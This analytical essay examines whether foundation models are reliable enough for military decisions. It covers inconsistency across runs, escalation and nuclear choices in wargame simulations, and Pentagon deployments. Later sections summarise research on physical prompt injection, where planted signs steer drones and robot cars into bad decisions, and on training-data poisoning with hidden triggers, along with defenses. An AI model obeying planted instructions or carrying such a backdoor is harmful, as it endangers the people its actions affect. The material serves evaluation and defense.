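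There are good reasons to expect a model's skill at puzzles to carry over only partly to war. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army officer, recalls Tolstoy's comparison of war with chess. A chess player sees the whole board and plays by fixed rules, whereas in war nobody sees everything, and chance, confusion and fear affect the outcome. Gallitelli also draws on Clausewitz, who stressed that the enemy reacts to whatever one does and that much of the information in war is wrong. The designer of a puzzle, even a very hard one, normally makes sure that the clues are true and that a solution exists.

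Even perfect reasoning can lead to false conclusions if the information is false. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that all birds can fly and validly concludes that penguins can. The US military also relied on misleading information in Vietnam, where it measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the numbers to please their superiors, and the count revealed little about the enemy's will to fight. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders considered it an effective measure. Gallitelli retells a joke from the period in which Pentagon officials feed all their figures into a computer, ask when they will win, and learn that they won in 1965. A model given the same figures might also have wrongly concluded that the US had won, even if its reasoning was flawless.

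When a soldier on the road has poor information, he can check his first explanation by moving to see the far side of the carrier, shouting to the people and watching how they react, or waiting to see whether anyone appears at the tree line. Most of the tests described here gave the model a fixed description or clip and asked for an answer, so they could not measure whether it could identify what to look at next.

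## Does the same situation get the same answer?

A commander who asks a model about the road with the tractor twice, five minutes apart, may get two different recommendations even though nothing on the road has changed. This is run-to-run inconsistency if the two inputs were identical, and prompt sensitivity if the commander reworded the question without changing its meaning. In both cases, one good answer is weaker evidence that the next will be good than it would be from a more consistent adviser.

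### Why the answers vary

Some of the variation is deliberate. The software normally picks each token by a random draw, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Say that the next word is either "hold", with a score of 2.0, or "engage", with a score of 1.0:

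| Temperature | "Hold" | "Engage" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (a common default) | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. On shared servers it often doesn't, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions.

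The lab sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the processing time from 26 seconds to 42.

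A model aboard a vehicle has no other users, so it should avoid much of this variation. But different chips or software versions can also change the results, so two vehicles running the same model may still get different answers. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, doesn't prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it makes the sampling repeatable but not the arithmetic.

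The form of a question also affects the answer. *Tinted Frames* (2026) took open-ended questions that vision-language models had answered correctly and rephrased them as yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Three models, including Qwen2.5-VL, then got more than 15% of them wrong. The models had evidently picked up the necessary visual information, so the new format probably caused the errors.

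The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), swapping two options changed 2.5% to 6.4% of gpt-oss-20B's answers, depending on the topic, and 22% to 33% of those from a model called Laya. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites one explanation, that models are sensitive to order when they are unsure between their top two or three choices.

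Finally, the model itself may change. Providers often offer a model name that points to the newest version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used such a name, and its main runs didn't record which version had answered. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that even a fixed open model can perform differently from one provider to another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions a method for detecting that a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version, which suggests that providers don't always announce such switches. An army could therefore end up relying on a version it never tested.

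### Different words or a different decision

Most of this variation is harmless. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true, and "stop, take cover and report" means the same as "halt, find cover and send a report". The variation matters when the recommendation changes from holding fire in one run to engaging in another.

It is easy to measure when the model picks from a short list. If a model says "engage" in 90% of runs on one scene and "hold fire" in the other 10%, two independent runs contradict each other when the first says "engage" and the second "hold fire", or the reverse:

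0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

If the model gives one answer in 90% of runs and the opposite answer in the rest, two officers who showed it the same scene would get opposite advice 18% of the time. At 99%, they would get opposite advice about 2% of the time.

Written recommendations are harder to compare. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise an American president during a crisis with China over Taiwan. For each model, they collected 20 answers at temperature 1.0, compared all 190 pairs, and repeated the process 20 times. Their inconsistency score is one minus BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, so 0 means identical texts and 1 means unrelated ones.

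To interpret the scores in between, the researchers had a model alter ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning.

All five models' answers to the same situation differed by much more than rewording would explain. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which had an inconsistency score of 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended spending $200 million to speed up automated defenses for the naval task force, and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. The models were more consistent when the researchers asked them to respond to a specific incident, probably because there were fewer sensible things to recommend.

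A high score doesn't always mean a contradiction, though. Both GPT-4 answers also recommended talks with China and United Nations involvement, and a president could follow most of the advice in both. The score can also miss a contradiction, because BERTScore is less sensitive to small errors when two texts use similar words. Two long plans that differ only in "hold fire" and "open fire" might be scored as nearly identical. The study is good evidence that the advice varied a lot, but it doesn't show how often the models reversed a decision.

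Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of a prompt, all with the same meaning, and ran each at temperature zero. The answers were about as consistent as answers to a single prompt at temperature 0.2, and significantly more consistent than those at 1.0. Inconsistency reached the level of temperatures around 0.6 to 0.8 only when they changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised, and good advice might well change with those. The abstract's claim that rewording a prompt can cause more inconsistency than sampling does is therefore stronger than the detailed results support. Still, rewording alone made the answers less consistent than the researchers expected of answers that mean the same thing. Two officers who phrase the same question differently could therefore get different advice from a model even at temperature zero.

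### Escalation and deadlines

Small differences can grow when each decision affects the next. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries, all run by the same model, which chose from a list of 27 actions each day for 14 days. The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran every setup ten times.

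In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average score rose by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted the jumps. In the scenario that began without a conflict, only 0.21% of the actions taken by GPT-3.5's countries were nuclear, but each simulation involved hundreds of actions, so they averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. These models are long obsolete, but low rates still add up in any system that makes many decisions.

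Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in nine open-ended games and twelve with a deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight deadline games. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Claude's median peak stayed at about 850, but its record fell from six wins in six open-ended games to two wins in six deadline games.

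GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice but did not choose it either time. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more severe one, and it did so after GPT-5.2 had already picked very severe moves.

The deadline may not fully explain the change. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so the games with deadlines also had different crises and stakes, as Payne acknowledges. The players also seem to have met only once in each scenario, so there is no way to tell how much of the change was chance. Reacting to a deadline also isn't necessarily inconsistent. A leader who will lose for good on turn 20 has less reason to wait than one who can recover later, and human leaders feel that pressure too.

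The result matters to military testers even if GPT-5.2's change of behavior was reasonable. Somebody who had watched only the open-ended games would have called the model passive, perhaps too passive. In the example of the tractor on the road, a model that recommends waiting might recommend something else when told that the company will round the bend in two minutes, so testers need to try the scenario both with and without the deadline.

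### Current models, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, is the largest recent measurement. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying which country made the decision, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

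| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear in some runs, not in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Newer versions of several of these models may be steadier. The 43% figure also sounds worse than it is, because one odd answer in five breaks the agreement. A model that gave its usual answer 84% of the time on every question would agree with itself in all five runs about 42% of the time (0.84 to the fifth power is 0.42), which is close to that figure. Consistency varies across real questions, and a model always gives the same answer to some but splits almost evenly between answers on others.

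The second column is more worrying because nuclear and conventional threats differ in substance. The most extreme swings were less common, with the same model giving both "no escalation" and a nuclear option on 11% of the questions. Agreement was higher on the other subjects, at 65% for arms control and 99% for whether a country should build nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no.

The researchers ran the models at temperature 1 and shuffled the options each time, so the results combine the effects of sampling and order. Order probably had the smaller effect in the escalation questions. The models chose each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position made no difference. Position had a clearer effect on Llama in arms control, where it chose the second of two options 65% of the time.

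A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek's high rate of nuclear answers came largely from inconsistency, since 78% of them were on questions where its other runs included non-nuclear choices. Jensen and colleagues conclude that a single run cannot characterize a model, and they decline to say how much consistency would be enough.

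Models' answers also vary in this way on non-nuclear questions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations for moral judgments about healthcare, ten times each. A model's most common answer accounted for a median of 63% to 84% of its runs, depending on the question.

### What a vote can fix

The obvious remedy is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. Say that each run is wrong 10% of the time and that the errors are independent. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three runs are wrong:

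10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The error rate falls from 10% to about 0.9%, and the vote need not be slow because the runs can happen at the same time.

However, this depends on the errors being independent. If the model gets 8 scenes in 100 wrong every time, perhaps because it fails to detect the tow cable, and random slips on the other 92 cause two more errors, it is still wrong 10% of the time. Voting removes nearly all of the random slips, but all five runs give the same wrong answer on the 8 hard scenes, so the error rate falls only to about 8%. This is probably closer to what happens in practice, at least for reading images, since GPT-6.1 repeated most of its errors when it listed the items on a computer screen a second time.

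Taking a majority vote across runs can make the model less accurate. If it is wrong about a scene in 60% of runs, a majority vote of five runs is wrong 68% of the time.

Disagreement between repeated runs may be more useful than the majority vote. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had the model Jev grade the same material five times, and between 2% and 4% of its verdicts on one set of answers changed at least once. Every change came in a case where the model's probability for one verdict was already within 0.1 of 0.5. If five runs split three to two on whether to engage, the split indicates a close case, and an officer who sees it learns more than one who sees only "engage". Software could send every split decision to a person, but this would miss every case in which all five runs give the same wrong answer.

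Some uses benefit from varied answers. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, said in Tech Brew's *ChatGPT likes to fight. For military AI researchers, that’s a problem* that a chatbot's unpredictability may be an asset when it plays a foreign power, because real opponents don't behave like the average player. The same model would need different settings when it advises the commander.

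### Soldiers vary too

People also give different answers to the same question. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) looks for this effect in models that give high-stakes advice.

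Jensen and colleagues tested a different kind of framing in the nuclear scenarios by adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was one possible response. The share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. These shifts are much smaller than the one in the disease experiment, but the questions are too different for a fair comparison. The added sentences also contain information, since a threat to a country's survival is a reason to consider stronger measures.

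A soldier whose briefing mentioned ambushes will probably see the people beside the carrier differently from one whose briefing mentioned refugees. Armies accept that soldiers vary but try to limit how much. Drills make the first response to a surprise nearly automatic, so two soldiers who disagree about the white cloth will both stop and take cover. Commander's intent and the rules on using force exclude some choices. Before an operation, a commander can also have subordinates explain the plan back in their own words, which exposes misunderstandings in time to correct them.

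Fine-tuning and written instructions are rough equivalents of training and briefing, but questioning works less well with a model than with a soldier. A commander can ask a lieutenant what would change his mind, and the lieutenant will usually remember the conversation the next day. A model's stated reason may not be the real one, and the model won't retain a correction in the next conversation unless somebody adds it to the model's instructions or a stored record.

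None of the four wargame studies tested soldiers on its scenarios, so they don't show whether soldiers are more consistent than the models. A platoon leader who answered the same escalation question five times might also change his mind. To test this, researchers would have to wait some weeks before repeating the question or disguise it, because he would remember his first answer. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers as a baseline, which would at least show how much experts differ from one another.

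### How much consistency a commander needs

How much consistency matters depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it drafts plans that an officer will compare and rewrite, an unusual draft in one run out of ten does little harm and might be useful. If it drives the vehicle, it can reasonably choose either side of the road, but it should not keep switching. If it can fire, how often it wrongly chooses to fire matters far more than how consistent it is overall.

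That rate has to be extremely low when the model decides again and again. Suppose it wrongly chooses "engage" in 1% of runs while it watches the people with the white cloth, and that it decides once a second. If the runs are independent, the chance that it fires within a minute is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

To keep the chance of an error in that minute below 1 in 1,000, the model would have to err in fewer than about 1 in 60,000 decisions. Showing this for one scene with 95% confidence would take roughly 180,000 error-free runs. It makes more sense to stop the model from firing on a single output, for example by requiring a person's approval.

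Consistency also isn't worth much by itself. A program that answers "hold fire" to everything is perfectly consistent. A soldier's judgment is valuable because it changes with the relevant details of a situation and not with the irrelevant ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly separates consistency from robustness under changed conditions, the ability to recognize likely failure, and the severity of failures. It adds that more capable systems are not automatically more reliable, so an army can't infer reliability from a high score on a test of capability.

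A useful test would therefore include pairs of scenes that should get different recommendations. In one version of the tractor scene, the carrier's gun points away, and in the other it follows the company. Within each version, testers would change things that should not matter, such as the wording, the order of the options and the lighting. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) similarly uses reworded questions, restyled images and partly hidden scenes. Testers should change one thing at a time so they can tell whether sampling or wording changed the answer. They should also repeat each version at the temperature the army will use.

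Before the test, experienced officers would sort the possible actions for each scene into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Switching between two acceptable actions would count as harmless, and the main result would be how often the model chooses an unacceptable one. Many scenes are better than many runs of a few, since runs on one scene tend to share their errors. Soldiers should take the same test twice, some weeks apart, so that the model's variation can be judged against theirs.

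The result would apply only to the version tested. The army would need a contract that forbids unannounced updates, or its own copy of the model, and it would have to repeat the test after every change to the model, the instructions or the hardware. By contrast, what a commander learns about a lieutenant over months remains mostly true the following week.

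## Can an opponent mislead the models?

The errors described so far were accidental, but in war an opponent also tries to cause errors. The people beside the carrier might, for example, hang up a board with writing on it. A soldier would treat the writing as something a person wants him to believe, and would wonder who put it there. A vision-language model processes the board and the commander's orders as parts of one input. Developers can mark which tokens are orders, but the model learns how much the marks matter only through training, and learns it imperfectly.

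A narrow classifier can't read, so it can't follow what is written on the board. Foundation models' other broad abilities also expose them to deception. A model that accepts documents, radio transcripts and sound can receive false information through each of them, and a model trained on the open web may have learned from pages an opponent wrote.

### Words that a model takes for labels

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described this problem in OpenAI's CLIP model. Some parts of the network respond to an idea in any form. One responds to pictures of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". This helps CLIP recognize drawings and statues, but it also means that CLIP can treat the written name of a thing as evidence that the thing is there. The OpenAI researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank,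 and the company warned that an attack of this kind needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a handwritten note that named something else. The models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. For comparison, the researchers also covered the writing and asked again:

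| Model | Correct with writing covered | Correct with writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| The CLIP encoder inside LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 (13B) | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 (34B) | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Across 99 models of CLIP's type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. The encoder in the first row chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. Both LLaVA models use that encoder, but the one with the larger language model recovered most of the lost accuracy. More knowledge evidently helps a model distinguish an object from the word written on it, which gives large models an advantage over the small ones aboard vehicles.

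Nobody gave the same test to people. Words do interfere with human perception, and people are slower to name the color a word is printed in when the word spells a different color. But they rarely get the color wrong, and few would mistake a clock for something else because of a note beside it.

### Words that a model takes for instructions

A false label corrupts a description, whereas a false instruction can change what a machine does. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on models that made decisions for drones and cars. They used simulators, real road photographs and a small robot car in a university building. Burbano and colleagues presented the work at a conference on machine-learning security in 2026. The table shows how often each model made the decision the attacker wanted:

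| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a particular car from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Deciding how to drive | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

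In the first three rows, the researchers tested the signs on images they had not used to design them, so the signs did not depend on one exact view. In the last two, success meant the car would drive into the vehicle ahead.

GPT-4o almost never made the wrong decision without a sign, but the signs worked better on it than on InternVL, an open model. The researchers think this is because GPT-4o reads better. GPT-4o did best of all on the sticky-note test, but the writing in that test had nothing to do with the question. These signs bore directly on the decision, and the researchers had searched for ones that worked.

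Simple signs often failed to mislead the model. In one case it stopped for pedestrians despite a sign, then went ahead when the researchers changed only the sign's colors. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), it isn't entirely clear why appearance matters so much. An operator therefore can't tell by looking at a sign whether it will mislead the model.

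The experiment assumed an attacker who knows the model's task and standing instructions, which an enemy often wouldn't. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks by someone who knew little more than the name of the model or system and had no access to the operator's requests. The attacks still succeeded 70% to 98% of the time across ten models in simulation, and more than 80% of the time on a real unmanned ground vehicle with a camera.

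Success rates were much lower in Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues' *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), which used plain printed notes not tuned to the models. Three models received photographs of a robot arm's workspace and planned how to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. The 20 misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never produced the errors.

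Clearer orders made the models more vulnerable to false notes. When the command spelled out the full sorting rule instead of just naming the right basket, the attack's success rate rose from 21.3% to 41.2% for Gemini and from 19.2% to 31.8% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that an explicit rule gives a false note something to overwrite.

### Reading a sign and doubting it

The models usually detected the conflict between the note and their orders. In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks on the sorting task, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note. In the robot car, GPT-4o similarly wrote that moving forward could make the vehicle hit something, then interpreted the sign as suggesting that it was safe to move forward.

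Samarakoon and colleagues also report how often each model mentioned a note and rejected it. Combining these figures gives a rough measure of doubt:

| Model | Mentioned the note and obeyed | Mentioned the note and rejected it | Share obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 485 | about 147 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 529 | about 376 | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | about 90 | about 345 | 21% |

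The researchers attribute Qwen's resistance mainly to inattention, because its reasoning usually didn't mention the note, and they reasonably warn that a more conspicuous note might succeed. But judging by their counts, Qwen was also the most skeptical of the three models when it did mention a note. These counts are approximate because they come from a keyword search of the models' stated reasons.

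Soldiers can be deceived too, which is why armies build dummy tanks. But a soldier knows that the enemy is trying to deceive him and that real orders come through his commander, not from roadside signs. If a sign makes no sense, he can look for another explanation, ask a comrade or call headquarters. In the landing simulation, the drone always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a misleading sign on the one covered in debris. It then chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. A human pilot would almost certainly have trusted the sight of the debris over the sign, though none of these studies tested people.

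### One trick and many copies

Suppose a trick has a 20% chance of fooling each of ten soldiers, who judge independently. On average it fools two of them, and the chance that it fools all ten is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If the soldiers are replaced with ten copies of one model that all see the same thing, the trick may fool either all of them or none. With the same 20% chance of working, it still fools two on average, but the chance that it fools all ten is 20%.

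In practice, soldiers can make the same mistakes because they share training and rumors, and copies of a model can make different ones because they see a sign from different angles and may draw different random tokens. But unlike a particular sentry, a model can be copied, so an opponent who obtains the same model can test thousands of signs on it in private and take only the best one to the battlefield.

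Using several different models helps against some tricks. In the sorting experiment, one note worked every time on Gemini under two of the three commands but never worked on GPT-4o or Qwen. Two other notes worked on all three models, with average success rates of 80% and 67%.

A soldier can guard against being misled by asking a comrade, who thinks separately. Robots that share a model may lack this protection. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated two kitchen robots whose actions came from a single request to GPT-4o mini. When misleading text appeared only in the observations of the robot listed first, the other robot acted on it in all five runs. When only the robot listed second received the text, the first was unaffected.

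In three of the five runs where the misleading text reached only the first robot, the team did what the attacker wanted and also finished its assigned job. A supervisor who checked only whether the job was done would have noticed nothing wrong. Querying the model separately for each robot reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, presumably because the robots still shared a memory and a task list. The experiment was small. Nagaraja and colleagues also inserted the text directly into the observations instead of having the robots read it through a camera, so their rates are an upper bound.

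### Planted training data

The planted training data that AI Now's researchers warn about can be in place years before a battle. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that controlling 0.1% of the training data was enough to instill specific behaviors, and estimated that tampering with Wikipedia alone could reach up to 0.27% of the data. If the necessary share stayed constant, an opponent would have to plant more data to mislead a larger model, so larger models would be safer.

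Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents matters much more than the share. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to make any of them write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the planted text came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion:

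420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

A share of 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as much.

A model with a planted trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the fault. An army that fine-tunes its own model isn't necessarily safe, because the number of planted examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues tampered with fine-tuning data.

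But an operator would notice gibberish immediately. The experiments used text models much smaller than today's leading ones, and they don't show that an opponent could make a vision-language model overlook a particular vehicle. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened another planted behavior, in which the model switched from English to German.

### What the defenses achieve

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defenses against their 20 notes. They warned the model to ignore any instructions in the scene, had the same model check its plan in a separate request, or used software to cover all writing before the model saw the image. These were the attackers' success rates:

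| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all writing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning is the simplest way to separate instructions from observations, and it helped a lot. But GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time under the most explicit command. The kitchen experiment suggests why a warning may not be enough. A bare instruction worked less well among a robot's observations than in its orders, so the model distinguished the two to some extent, but more persuasive framing nearly eliminated the difference.

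Covering the writing worked in all 5,400 trials, though these were 540 combinations of note, layout, command and model, each run ten times. It also stops the model from reading mine warnings or the word "ambulance" on a van. Burbano and colleagues object that this gives up the ability that made the model attractive, and that checking who issued an instruction works only where the machine can identify everyone it should obey. A stranger holding up a sign to warn of a collapsed bridge would fail that check. Burbano and colleagues want machines to assess whether an instruction suits the situation and the mission, but they haven't tested a way to do it.

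None of these experiments measured what an army would gain by checking one sensor against another. Such checks are promising when the deception concerns a physical fact. A distance sensor with a fixed rule to stop before obstacles would probably have stopped the robot car in time, regardless of the words on the sign, but it couldn't establish whether the people beside a carrier are surrendering.

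The effect of hardened training, which means training a model on examples of deception, is also unmeasured here. Training does seem to matter, since versions of one CLIP-type network scored from 68% to 92% on the sticky-note photographs, depending on their training data. To counter planted data, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) recommends integrity checks, which detect changes to web content after it was listed for a collection. Six collections adopted the checks, but the checks can't detect material that was already false when it was listed.

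The largest gap in the evidence is that the three measured defenses were tested only against notes that weren't written to defeat them. An enemy who learns that an army warns its models about signs will look for a sign that works despite the warning.

### Compared with a narrow classifier

Researchers have long been able to make narrow classifiers misread stop signs by altering the signs' surfaces, and a decent decoy may fool a classifier without any such research. A foundation model has knowledge that could help it detect some of these tricks. The language model in the driving-simulator experiment could often tell that a stop sign was only a picture on a billboard, a distinction that a classifier trained to find stop signs cannot represent.

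No study has put foundation models and simpler perception systems through the same set of deceptions, so nobody can say which fails more often. Burbano and colleagues state that simpler perception systems are immune to attacks like theirs. They didn't test this, but it is very plausible, because those systems can't follow written instructions. Wider knowledge therefore makes a model harder to fool about what an object is, at least when the model is large, but easier to fool about what to do. The second effect probably matters more for a machine that acts on its own conclusions, because a deceived planner can abandon its orders, whereas a deceived classifier produces a wrong label.

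## What military programs let the models do

The US military uses foundation models mostly for desk work. It has also begun using them for intelligence and planning, and it pays companies to try them on drones and vehicles. The cost of an error depends heavily on the task:

| Task | US example | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | GenAI.mil, a portal where staff use commercial chatbots | Waste time or money |
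| Intelligence summaries | Claude inside Maven, a system that combines battlefield data | Mislead everyone who reads the summary |
| Planning advice | Models on secret and top-secret networks | Put a bad option before a commander |
| Translating spoken orders | A competition for voice-controlled drone swarms | Send drones to do something nobody ordered |
| Target recognition | Projects that a congressional watchdog reviewed in 2026 | Mark a civilian vehicle as a target |
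| Control of a vehicle | Scout AI's Fury | Drive or fire when it should wait |

Official strategy gives AI a supporting role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Pentagon's strategy documents leave decisions to military leaders and other authorized personnel. A person can easily review a memo that a model writes, but nobody can review every turn an AI-driven vehicle makes.

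### Office work and reports

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to troops, civilian employees and contractors. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. When the second Trump administration began, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a weekly figure larger than Harper's all-time total, so one official probably had an older number or counted differently.

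Neither figure shows whether the answers were right. US senator Elizabeth Warren made this complaint in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, pointing out that the department's evidence of success consisted of the numbers of users, prompts and agents (Warren, 2026).

MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. A chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star uses a curated collection of approved guidance to tell Army recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. The chatbot's role is close to the limited one that Probasco and colleagues recommend, because the task is narrow and a recruiter can look up the rule.

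Another tool, built for a World Cup task force, writes spot reports, or short accounts of something observed. It cut the time needed to write one from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. In the case of the tractor on the road, the soldier's report largely determines what the commander does next. A report that arrives about 18 minutes sooner gives the commander more time to respond, but if it omits the white cloth, the commander may use that time to arrange a strike. MeriTalk gives no error rates for the tool or for the people who wrote the reports before.

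Army Cyber Command is giving its AI agents more duties, including attacking other networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying that for now a human checks all of the agents' work. The command plans to let the agents do more on their own as they show they can do so.

This is a sensible way to extend trust, but a clean record is limited evidence of reliability. It takes about 300 flawless tasks to show that an agent errs in fewer than 1 in 100. An agent that passed this test and then handled 1,000 tasks a day unsupervised could still make nearly ten errors a day. The record also covers only the kinds of task that came up while people were checking, and an opponent on the network will try to create a new kind.

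### Intelligence and planning on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some were already under contract while others were still settling the details. The announcements included no prices or availability dates. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public, according to Warren.

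The department's stated purposes are to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". The second and third correspond roughly to the later steps of adaptive judgment, which are working out what a scene means and choosing what to do. The experiments on those steps gave mixed results, and few compared the models with trained people. The department has published no such comparison for these agreements. Warren asked how it tests models from different companies against each other for a particular use.

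Classified work with foundation models began before these agreements. Claude was already in use through the software company Palantir's Maven toolkit. According to a headline by Harper, Maven has more than 100,000 users, but not all of them necessarily use Claude, since the system also includes older software.

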